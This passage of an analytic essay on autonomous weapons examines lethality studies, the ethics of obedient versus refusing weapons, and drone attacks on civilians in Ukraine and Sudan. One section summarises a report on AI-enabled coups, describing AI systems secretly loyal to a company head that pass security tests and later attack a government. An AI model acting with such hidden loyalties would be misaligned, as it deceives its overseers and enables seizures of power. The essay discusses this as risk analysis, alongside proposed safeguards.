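Zimring checked whether the difference reflected the attackers rather than the weapons, since people who really want to kill might choose guns. He studied four weeks of records in detail and used the location of the wounds as a sign of intent. About 70% of knife attacks caused wounds to the head, neck or torso, compared with 56% of gun attacks, so the people with knives seem to have been at least as intent on killing.

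He also deliberately biased the comparison against his own conclusion by counting every gun attack as serious, but a knife attack only if it left a puncture wound in a vital area. Gun attacks were still fatal two and a half times as often.

This was not an experiment, and Zimring was cautious about what would happen if guns disappeared, saying only that the effect on homicides appeared to be "quite substantial". Reason (1977), a libertarian magazine, cited two works that rejected his method. It also suggested that Americans may do less harm with knives because their culture doesn't treat the knife as a serious weapon. If so, some of the fivefold difference comes from the users.

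Comparing guns with other guns largely avoids this problem. Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, studied criminal shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014. They took almost all the fatal shootings and a random sample of the others, and could determine the calibre (bullet width) in 367 cases. After adjusting for characteristics of the victim, setting and neighbourhood, they found that the odds of death (deaths per survivor) were 2.3 times as high for medium-calibre guns as for small-calibre ones, and 4.5 times as high for large-calibre ones.

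The gun's calibre had no detectable link with the reason for the shooting, the number of shots or wounds, or where the bullets hit. In those respects, it was as if attackers had been given their guns at random. Braga and Cook calculated that gun homicides would have fallen by 39.5% if every attacker had used a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed.

The exact numbers are uncertain. In the unadjusted counts, the odds of death were only about 1.5 times as high for medium calibres and three times as high for large ones. People who chose large guns may also have been more determined in ways that police files don't record. But intent would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain the whole result, and Braga and Cook looked for signs of such a difference and found none.

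A more powerful weapon isn't always deadlier in practice. *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed* (Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) notes that some earlier, limited studies of American mass shootings found higher fatality rates with handguns than with rifles. In such cases, how close the attacker gets and how long the attack lasts may matter more than the power of the gun.

Experts also disagree about what attackers would do without guns. Braga and Cook cite a survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Experts who favoured permissive gun laws typically thought that 90% of the gun homicides a policy prevented would happen anyway by other means, while those who favoured restrictive laws typically thought 20% would. The same question arises for autonomous weapons. If someone who couldn't get a drone swarm would use a truck bomb instead, the swarm would add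 only the deaths beyond those the bomb would have caused.

### Scoring a weapon's lethality

Military analysts have long measured lethality as a property of weapons. In the early 1960s, the American military historian Trevor Dupuy and his colleagues developed a Theoretical Lethality Index to compare weapons from different periods. As the Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) explains, the index multiplies five factors:

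lethality = rate of fire × targets per strike × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The five factors multiply, so doubling two of them makes the weapon four times as lethal, and a weapon that never works scores zero. None of the factors describes what the user wants. According to the Dupuy Institute, his group defined lethality as a weapon's "inherent capability" to kill people or disable equipment in a given period.

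This is nearly the opposite of the operator argument, but it is also incomplete. The score measures what a weapon could do, so a rifle locked in a cupboard keeps its score without hurting anyone. The index also leaves out how many people it takes to use the weapon. A piloted drone and an autonomous one with the same speed, range, charge and accuracy would get about the same score, although only the piloted one needs a person to fly it. The operator argument also leaves out this difference, which matters most to Russell's scalability claim.

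### Does the argument prove too much?

The operator argument can also be made about a nuclear bomb, which has no aims of its own and stays in its bunker unless people decide to use it. A responsible government might keep one only to deter an attack, while a reckless one might drop it on a city. If the argument shows that autonomous weapons pose no special danger in themselves, it shows the same about nuclear bombs.

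Hardly anyone believes that a weapon is only as lethal as the person who uses it. Governments guard uranium and try to keep nuclear weapons out of irresponsible hands because a person with a nuclear weapon can do much more harm than a person with a rifle.

Szelowski has a reasonable answer. Besides making the hammer comparison, he says that autonomous robots have no unique effects, whereas a nuclear bomb plainly does. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it means accepting that a weapon can be especially dangerous because of what it can do, whoever holds it. The hammer comparison therefore can't settle whether autonomous weapons are dangerous. We have to look at their effects, including the combined effects of as many as one person can launch.

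He similarly concedes that landmines cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and he describes the treaty against them as a protection against indiscriminate killing. A landmine also has no aims, and a person always chooses where to put it.

### Willing people and deaths per person

Zimring described a city's homicide rate as the number of serious attacks multiplied by the dangerousness of the weapons. The same reasoning works for mass killing:

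deaths = willing people × deaths each can cause

The operator argument is about how many people are willing to kill, while Dupuy's index covers part of what determines how many deaths each of them can cause. The potential death toll is the product of these two numbers, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda shows how many people mass killing requires when each killer can cause only a few deaths. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. Some had guns and grenades, but many used machetes and clubs. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in 2004 that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence.

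That comes to an average of between 2.4 and 4.6 deaths per participant, though some people killed many times and others joined a group attack without killing anybody. The organisers still had to persuade, order or frighten roughly 200,000 people into joining in.

The table compares this with invented cases in which ten people launch autonomous drones. Either one in ten or one in a thousand of the drones kills somebody, which were the best and worst rates for the attacker in the earlier examples with ordinary drones.

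| Case | Willing people | Deaths each can cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | 175,000 to 210,000 | 2.4 to 4.6 | 500,000 to 800,000 |
| 100,000 drones, one in a thousand kills | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 drones, one in ten kills | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Five million drones, one in ten kills | 10 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Any number of drones, nobody willing to use them | 0 | Any number | 0, apart from accidents |

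The operator argument is correct in the row with nobody willing, because even an enormous arsenal causes no deliberate deaths there. In the other rows, the user supplies the intent and the weapon determines how many people that user can kill. However much they hated their victims, ten people with machetes who killed at the Rwandan rate would cause between 24 and 46 deaths.

Replacing 200,000 killers would take five million drones, as the table shows, which is slightly more than Ukraine was making in a year by 2025. At the one minute per drone assumed earlier, ten people working full-time would need about four years to prepare them, and five hundred people would need about a month.

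But five hundred is still about one four-hundredth of the number who took part in the Rwandan genocide. Most of the five hundred would also not have to be willing in the same sense, because someone who unpacks drones in a warehouse, unlike someone who attacks a neighbour with a machete, may not know what they are for.

The formula simplifies by treating intent and weapons as separate. If Latour is right, a weapon may make its holder more willing to kill. A weapon may also let a leader do without soldiers who would have refused. Conversely, people who want to kill on a large scale will look for weapons that let them do so. These effects make it harder to say how many deaths a given weapon adds, but they give no reason to think it adds none.

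### Who is the user when the machine picks the target?

The operator argument refers to "the person who uses" a weapon. That person is easy to identify when the weapon is a rifle, but with an autonomous drone it might be the commander who ordered the launch, the engineers who trained the software, or the official who approved it.

Quillette's defence of combat robots argues that a human makes the decision when installing the rules. It holds responsible whoever signs off on the weapon's configuration, the commander of the unit, or both. It calls the people who trained the software reckless or negligent if they can't explain its choices. The essay agrees with many critics that punishing the machine would be pointless because it feels nothing.

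The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. Suppose one kills a group of civilians. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would sometimes choose badly, and they couldn't foresee this particular choice. The commander didn't choose the victims either, and the machine can't properly be blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an adult to be fully responsible for everything they do, but are too immature to be fully responsible themselves. He thought it would be wrong to use weapons that created a responsibility gap, because somebody should answer for every death in war.

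Galliott replies that Sparrow has invented a problem. He thinks the comparison with child soldiers greatly exaggerates what machine learning can do and overlooks the many people involved in even the most autonomous systems, who can share responsibility in different degrees. The New York Times essay adds that blame is hard to divide after any collective failure, such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, not just those involving robots.

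The gap looks narrower if we separate responsibility for a particular death from responsibility for taking a risk. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 people, a program that was 99% accurate would wrongly flag about a hundred civilians. A commander who knew that figure and launched the drones anyway wouldn't know which civilians would die, but she would clearly be responsible for exposing all of them to danger. If she didn't know the figure because she hadn't asked, Quillette's charge of negligence seems fair.

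Blame is harder to assign if the army tested the software carefully and it still failed in a way that no reasonable person could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for those deaths, but the same can be true when a well-maintained aircraft crashes. Sparrow's argument is more convincing for a future weapon that keeps learning after its release, since its behaviour could drift away from anything its makers had tested.

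Even if Quillette is right that there is no gap, that does little to support the operator argument. Suppose an engineer installs a rule on ten thousand drones and a commander launches them. If the human decision was made at installation, the drones make no further decisions, and every death that follows comes from that one rule and one launch, whereas a soldier with a rifle has to decide to fire again for each new victim. The more firmly we place the decision with a person at the start, the more deaths a single decision can cause, which is the scalability claim.

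## Does perfect obedience make mass killing less likely or more likely?

Perfectly obedient weapons would probably reduce unauthorised killings by soldiers, but they would also make it easier for a ruler to carry out a massacre. The second effect matters more for mass killing, because leaders have organised nearly all of the largest massacres.

To isolate the effect of obedience, suppose engineers have closed the gap between an order and its intent, so that a weapon does exactly what its commander wants. Soldiers sometimes don't. Some kill civilians whom their orders protect, and some spare civilians whom their orders condemn. An obedient machine would do neither, so putting it in a soldier's place would have roughly this effect:

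change in deaths = deaths that refusals would have prevented − deaths from killings that nobody ordered

People who defend autonomous weapons mostly write about the killings that nobody ordered, and their critics mostly write about the refusals.

### Ronald Arkin's case

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Ronald Arkin, is the best-known argument that robots would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

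His best reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching driver is a bomber may shoot, because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, and if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine. A robot also feels no fear or desire to avenge a dead friend.

Arkin adds that people under stress tend to ignore information that contradicts what they already believe, which he thinks contributed to the Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. Engineers could build robots without this weakness and give them more sensors than any person could follow. He also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could report crimes, and that soldiers might commit fewer if they knew they could be reported.

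Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army survey in Iraq. An Army team did the fieldwork between August and October 2006 and examined troops' ethical behaviour for the first time, according to Harben (2007) in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. The table shows some of the answers Arkin cites.

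| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

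Seventeen percent of the troops thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About 10% admitted hitting or kicking noncombatants, or damaging their property, when it wasn't necessary. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat different figures for the soldiers in the same survey: 13% had damaged property without need, 6% had hit or kicked someone, and only 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

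These answers are disturbing, but they don't show how many civilians the troops killed unlawfully, which is the number Arkin's comparison requires. Someone who says he wouldn't report a killing may never have seen one. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, and credited leadership and training. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted mistreating people, but she was right that attitudes differ from actions.

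Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. After another survey in 2007 found much the same behaviour, a US general in Iraq introduced a 60-to-90-minute lesson in which leaders showed their own troops clips from war films and discussed them. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the lesson with 421 afterwards. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

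The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers may be less willing to admit misconduct after an ethics lesson, so the training's true effect may be smaller. Still, a robot ought to outperform well-trained soldiers, not just the ones in Arkin's figures. The study also gives Arkin some support, because frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. This suggests that robots would prevent the most crimes by replacing soldiers in the heaviest fighting.

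### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a program, called an ethical governor, to keep a robot within the law. The governor sits between the robot's planning software and its weapons, so the robot cannot fire unless the governor allows it (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*).

The designers write the law of war and the army's rules of engagement as logical constraints, some of which forbid an attack while others require one. When the planning software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against all of them. It permits the attack only if no constraint forbids it, at least one requires it, and the expected harm to civilians is not out of proportion to the target's military value. Otherwise it blocks the attack, has the planning software look for another plan, and warns the operator which constraint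 the attack would have broken.

A drone might find enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. Its orders may require it to attack them, but the governor will block the attack if another constraint protects cemeteries.

The governor, like the look-up table in Quillette's essay, starts from the recognition program's label, so it cannot correct a mistaken one. Arkin lists better recognition of noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with turning international law into rules a computer can use. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever design such a safeguard. Arkin's team had a prototype by 2009, but it ran in simulation, where the programmers supplied the facts.

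Even a perfect governor wouldn't address Russell's main objection, that armies with robots might attack far more often. Russell also doubts that armies would always keep the robots' "humanitarian setting" at 100%. He thinks the optimistic view is inconsistent because it assumes both that well-trained soldiers from civilised countries break the rules so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists would never use robots to break them.

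Arkin could answer that he is only describing an army that wants to obey the law. His argument is good for such an army, at least once the recognition works, but it doesn't cover a commander who orders the crime.

### When the order is the crime

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales who has campaigned with Russell for a ban, worries about that commander and warns that robots will follow any order, "however evil". Arkin counts a robot's lack of anger as an advantage, but a robot also lacks pity. Russell thinks autonomous weapons are well suited to repression because they are "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy".

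Human Rights Watch sees some merit in machines' lack of fear and anger, but argues that other human emotions protect civilians. A ruler who orders his army to fire on its own people has to worry that the soldiers will refuse or turn on him. He would not have that worry if he could send autonomous weapons instead.

The paper mostly offers evidence that people find it hard to kill. It quotes a retired US Army Ranger who concluded that soldiers will often die before they can overcome their resistance to killing. Arkin uses similar research for the opposite purpose. He cites the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of one group of infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, and he treats this as a failing.

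Historians have since questioned whether Marshall ever collected the data to support his figure. Even if he did, the figure would be weak evidence of how willing soldiers are to kill civilians. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the research mostly concerns enemy combatants, and assumes that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill bystanders. History gives some reason to doubt this assumption, though it is a natural one.

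### Who refused, and what difference it made

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and villagers hiding in a bunker. He told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the villagers, and had about ten people flown to safety. After he reported the killings, commanders ordered the company to stop.

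Thompson saved lives, but most of the victims were already dead when he intervened. A few soldiers in the company had refused to shoot, and the others had kept killing.

My Lai fits both sides of the argument. Many of the soldiers were angry about friends they had lost, which supports Arkin's point, but they were also following Lieutenant William Calley's orders to kill the villagers. Calley claimed that his captain had ordered the killing, which the captain denied. Obedient robots under Calley's command would have killed the villagers too.

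When Petrov reported a malfunction instead of a missile attack in 1983, he was exercising judgement more than refusing to obey, since nobody had ordered him to kill anyone. But, as Scharre noted, a machine in his place would only have followed its program.

The record of Reserve Police Battalion 101 is much more discouraging. On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told this German unit of some 500 men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to do it. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen men stepped out at first. More dropped out once the shooting began, but he estimates that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot continued until about 1,500 people were dead. By late 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another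 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

Most of the men were middle-aged reservists, and Browning found no sign that those who refused suffered serious punishment. He emphasises the pressure to conform, while Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, blames the men's antisemitism. On either account, the men's reluctance did not save the victims. Many of the men were so distressed after Józefów that commanders gave much of the later shooting to less reluctant auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war. Commanders using autonomous weapons would not face this problem, because the weapons would have no reluctance to kill.

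A refusal matters most when nobody can easily take the refuser's place. Petrov was in that position, unlike the riflemen at Józefów. If twelve of 500 riflemen step out, the other 488 can still do the killing, and it takes only slightly longer. But if an order has to pass through ten people in turn, and each independently has the same 2.4% chance of refusing, the chance that somebody stops it is about 22%.

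The argument from Human Rights Watch is about rulers, and soldiers' refusals to obey them have had mixed results. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, KGB special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and its soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

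A list of massacres also understates how much killing soldiers' reluctance prevents, because a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI more capable than people could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a ruler's orders. Today even a dictator needs many of them to cooperate, which makes it hard for a small group to seize power. With AI doing their work, a coup might need only a handful of people, or even one, and it could happen in an established democracy.

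They describe several routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every security test and later attack the government. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers until nobody could resist them.

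Replacing an army in this way would take machines that can do much more than kill. A drone can fire into a crowd, but it can't run a prison, guard a ministry or repair other drones, and the people who do those jobs can still refuse. A ruler with today's drones would still need some willing soldiers, though fewer than without them.

The report is also about seizing power, not mass killing. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow might see no reason for a massacre. But if he wanted one, he would not have to fear a mutiny or recruit killers, whereas the organisers of the Rwandan genocide recruited roughly 200,000.

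Obedience can also prevent coups. The officers who overthrew Chile's elected president in 1973 disobeyed him, and the regime they set up killed about 3,000 people. Machines that obeyed only the lawful government would not have joined the coup. So it matters whom the machines obey, as well as how reliably they obey.

### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

One proposed remedy is to build weapons that can refuse orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* gives the example of a drone that detects women and children nearby while on its way to destroy an enemy vehicle. The drone is deep behind enemy lines and out of contact with its operator, so it can spare them only by calling off the attack on its own.

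That is a fairly easy case, because a law-abiding commander would probably agree. The harder case is a commander who knows about the children and orders the attack anyway. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider several possible grounds for refusing an order. It might be manifestly unlawful, break the law of war in a less obvious way, break a country's own rules of engagement, or seem immoral.

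A weapon that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, is the easiest to defend, because soldiers already have a duty to refuse such orders. If weapons refused whatever their programmers considered immoral, those programmers would have a veto over the army's orders.

Whoever decides what a weapon will refuse to do gains some power. If a ruler's ministry decides, it can define protesters as terrorists, and the weapon will kill them without breaking a rule. If the manufacturer decides, it could block a lawful government, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic might, or secretly make the weapon loyal to the company. An international body might be more neutral, but governments are unlikely to let one control the software in their weapons.

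A ruler may also be able to switch the refusal off. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that his design has a "positive override", which lets a human order the robot to fire after the governor has refused. A message then goes to military lawyers, who review the attack afterwards. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which would make operators explicitly accept responsibility before a mission. These measures would not deter a ruler who appoints the lawyers, though they might well deter a soldier who fears a court martial.

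Armies will want an override because some refusals will be mistakes. Suppose one order in a thousand is unlawful, and the software refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of a thousand orders, it would refuse about eleven, about ten of them lawful. Commanders would soon get used to overriding it.

A weapon that can refuse orders could still meet the main demand of campaigners, who want to stop machines from attacking without a human decision. If it could fire only when a human ordered it and the software raised no objection, a human would still have decided on every attack. A 2015 paper from the Holy See, quoted by Human Rights Watch, makes a stricter demand. It calls it immoral to use "a weapon the behavior of which we cannot completely control", which, taken literally, would rule out a weapon that can refuse. Refusal can also conflict with human control when holding fire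 could lead to deaths, for example if a ship's gun refuses to shoot down a missile that it has mistaken for an airliner.

Davidson and his colleagues want to make it harder for one person to control the machines. They propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that outside experts check those systems for hidden loyalties. More people would then be in a position to refuse, like the ten people who each have to pass on an order. These measures would work best in countries that already have independent courts and legislatures, where a massacre is less likely.

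### When obedience saves lives

The effect of obedience depends mainly on who wants to kill the civilians.

| Who wants to kill the civilians? | What human soldiers tend to do | Likely effect of obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Individual soldiers, against orders | Some of them kill | Fewer deaths |
| Officers rebelling against a lawful government | Mostly follow their officers | Fewer deaths, if the machines obey the government |
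| A ruler with plenty of willing killers | Mostly obey | As many deaths, or more if the machines kill faster |
| A ruler whose troops might refuse | Refuse, delay or turn on him | More deaths |

Killings that nobody ordered are usually much smaller than those rulers organise. At Haditha in Iraq in 2005, US marines killed 24 civilians after a bomb killed one of their comrades. Suppose obedient weapons saved 1,000 civilians a year from crimes like that. They would still cause more deaths than they prevented if they raised the yearly chance of a genocide on the scale of Rwanda's by more than 0.2 percentage points, because 0.2% of 500,000 deaths is 1,000.

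Nobody can estimate that chance nearly that precisely. But the calculation suggests that a law-abiding army could be right about how many lives its own robots would save and still do harm overall, if its designs reached a government that wanted to use them for a massacre.

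## Who could get autonomous weapons, and who is using drones against civilians now?

States could make enough autonomous weapons to kill thousands of people. Armed groups could probably do so only with a state's help, and one person acting alone almost certainly couldn't. Armies and armed groups already use drones to kill civilians in Ukraine and Sudan, but the evidence suggests people control most of those drones.

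### What keeps the listed weapons rare

Nuclear weapons are rare mainly because the material for them is scarce. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants to make, and inspectors and satellite analysts look for those plants. Nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no armed group has ever made or stolen one.

Chemical weapons need less equipment, but they are hard to make and spread. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had plenty of money, trained chemists and its own factory, yet it killed few people. Its attempts at biological weapons apparently killed nobody. Biological weapons take specialist skill, but they are the hardest of the three to detect because laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicine.

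A small drone needs no rare material, and many of its parts also go into ordinary products. Once somebody has written the targeting software, copying it costs almost nothing. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft.

But one small drone can do far less harm than one nuclear bomb, so the main obstacle to using autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction is getting enough of them.

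| Weapon | Main obstacle | What might give the maker away | Deaths the first one could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Rare material and large plants | The plants, the material, test explosions | Tens of thousands or more |
| Chemical | Making enough and spreading it | Purchases of controlled chemicals, accidents | A handful to thousands |
| Biological | Specialist skill | Often little | None to millions, if the disease spreads |
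| Small autonomous drone | Making many and getting them to work together | Bulk orders, explosives, tests, helpers | Usually a few at most |

Getting many drones to work together is a separate problem. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could collide or chase the same victim, while ten thousand form about 50 million. Engineers can give each drone simple rules for reacting to nearby drones instead of planning for every pair. Some faults will still appear only when thousands fly at once, and a test that large is hard to hide.

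Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals, armed groups and criminals find some autonomous weapons "easy to purchase or even to create", according to Mother Jones. She may well be right about a single crude weapon, but ten thousand of them would not necessarily be easy to get.

### Kherson

The Dnipro River separates Russian and Ukrainian troops around the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, found that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians across the river since July 2024, hitting people on foot and on bicycles, as well as cars, buses and ambulances. The Commission interviewed 91 people and worked out where 124 videos of attacks had been filmed. It concluded that the attacks were war crimes and, because they were widespread and organised, also the crime against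 humanity of murder.

Most of the drones were reusable commercial models that the attackers had modified to drop explosives. A camera on each drone let the pilot follow a person in real time. Some pilots waited to drop the explosive until a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors. Telegram channels, apparently run by the units or people close to them, posted the footage and called the pilots "hunters".

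The drones' cameras make the pilots' intent unusually clear. A gunner who shells a town can claim he was aiming at soldiers, but these pilots could see their victims, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the places it investigated. Autonomous drones might not have sent live video, and investigators would then have had to prove intent from the drones' orders and settings.

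By October 2025, the UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) had traced the attacks along more than 300 kilometres of waterfront. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. Thousands more had fled, and the Commission concluded that the attacks were meant to drive them out. It couldn't finish investigating Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, partly because Russia gave it no access and didn't answer its questions. Civilians in Russian-held areas have also been hurt. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) puts 89% of the civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukrainian-controlled territory, which leaves about a tenth elsewhere.

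The attacks around Kherson partly support the argument that a weapon's harm depends on who uses it. Both armies fly the same commercial drones, often just to watch enemy troops, but operators around Kherson chose to hunt civilians with them. The choice of weapon mattered too, because a soldier with a cannon across a river could hardly have followed one cyclist down a street. The drones' precision made it easier to kill civilians deliberately, much as Russell feared it would.

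The attacks were cheap, but they didn't kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. In August 2024, the governor of Kherson Province reported about 3,300 drone attacks in thirty days that killed seven people and injured 112. That is roughly one death per 470 attacks, between the best and worst rates in the earlier worked example. Some of the attacks were presumably aimed at buildings or troops. We can't infer from this rate how lethal autonomous drones would be, since they might lose a victim whom a skilled pilot would have chased.

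According to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), short-range drones killed 418 civilians across Ukraine in the first half of 2026, up from 218 a year earlier. They had killed 395 in the first three years of the full-scale war. Other weapons still kill more civilians. Of the 437 killed in July 2026, missiles and long-range drones killed 183 and airstrikes killed 105, according to UN figures cited in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

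### Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. A UN press release, published by allAfrica as *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026), attributes more than 80 percent of civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drones. All 1,390 people in that count died, though some news reports call them casualties, which usually includes the injured. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, in *الطائرات المسيرة مسئولة عن نحو 75% من وفيات المدنيين في حرب السودان*, reports that drones killed at least 1,120 people.

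| Period in 2026 | Civilian deaths the UN confirmed | Killed by drones | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 1,390 | At least 1,120 | About 81% |
| July to October | 840 | Nearly 520 | About 62% |
| Ten months together | Over 2,230 | Over 1,630 | About 73% |

The UN thinks the true numbers are higher. Drones' share may be lower than the table suggests, because investigators can probably confirm a strike on a crowded market more easily than a shooting in a village with no phone network. In the first half of the year, UN investigators documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities.

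Single attacks in Sudan have been far deadlier than those around Kherson. *UN Fact-Finding Mission Finds Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes*, a rights group's summary on allAfrica of a September 2026 UN investigation, describes an attack on the town of Kalogi. Drones hit a kindergarten during a school ceremony, then the people who came to help, then a vehicle taking the wounded to hospital. They killed 114 people, about 60 of them children. The total death toll was sixteen times that of the 3,300 attacks around Kherson. The size of the explosive and the crowd can evidently matter more than the number of drones.

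The army has also killed civilians this way. The investigators blamed it for a strike on a hospital in Ad-Da'ein that killed at least 70 people. Both sides have denied abuses in the past, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2026).

Mother Jones, citing the UN report, writes that semi-autonomous drones carried out some of the strikes in Sudan. The UN's press release doesn't mention autonomy, and the other evidence points to human operators. According to Global Issues' *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds* (2026), up to 2,000 former Colombian military contractors helped the RSF operate combat drones, artillery and other advanced weapons. The rights group's summary puts the number at 350 to 2,000.

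The RSF therefore did not need drone factories or enough skilled pilots of its own. The UN investigators believe that a network of people and companies in the United Arab Emirates, Chad, Libya and Somalia supplied it with weapons and foreign personnel. The Emirates call the allegations a "false media campaign". Autonomous drones would let a group like the RSF hire fewer contractors, who cost money, can refuse to fly and may later reveal what they did.

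Other weapons have probably killed far more people in Sudan since 2023 than drones have, even if the UN has missed most of the drones' victims. The New Arab's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war* cites an estimate of more than 200,000 deaths over that period.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A jammer breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot by blocking the signals with radio noise. The link is often weakest near the end of the flight, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to any jammers protecting the target, so armies have the most reason to automate that part of the flight first. Mother Jones reports that AI takes control of many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres.

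Stronger jamming gives armies a reason to hand control to software earlier in a drone's flight. If the link fails 500 metres from the target, the software only has to follow something the pilot has already marked. If it fails several kilometres away, the pilot may not have seen a target yet, so the drone has to find and choose one itself. An army that only wanted a drone that could withstand jamming can therefore end up with an autonomous weapon. Armies can also avoid jamming and keep the pilot in control by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, as both armies in Ukraine do.

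Civilians rarely have jammers, so someone who wants to attack them has less need for autonomous drones. But an army that develops these drones for the front could then use the same software against a town. Jamming gives armies outside Ukraine a reason to develop them too. Human Rights Watch's *Fanning the Flames*, a 2024 report on weapons in Sudan, found that both sides had drone jammers.

### Who could kill thousands?

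At Choussat's $500 per drone, matching the immediate death toll at Hiroshima would cost $350 million at the highest rate of deaths per drone in the earlier worked example, which most states could afford. At the lowest rate, it would cost $35 billion, which only a few states could afford.

States such as China, Russia and Ukraine already have drone factories, but they have not demonstrated software that can reliably find people across a whole city. A state that wants a massacre can also use artillery or bombers, which it probably has. Autonomous drones would appeal to it mostly if it wanted to kill one group and spare another, or to hide its part in the attack.

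Armed groups have used drones for a decade. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial drones in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. One of the deadliest attacks came in October 2023, when drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people by the government's count. A group could kill thousands over months or years of such attacks. To kill thousands at once, it would need either a very large explosion in a dense crowd or many thousands of small drones, which a state would probably have to supply.

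An individual is much more limited. In November 2024, the FBI arrested a man in Nashville who, prosecutors said, was about to fly a drone with explosives into an electricity substation. Some of his supposed accomplices were undercover FBI employees. A lone attacker who avoided arrest might kill several people with a drone, or dozens in a crowd, but an individual can already kill that many without one. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people with a truck.

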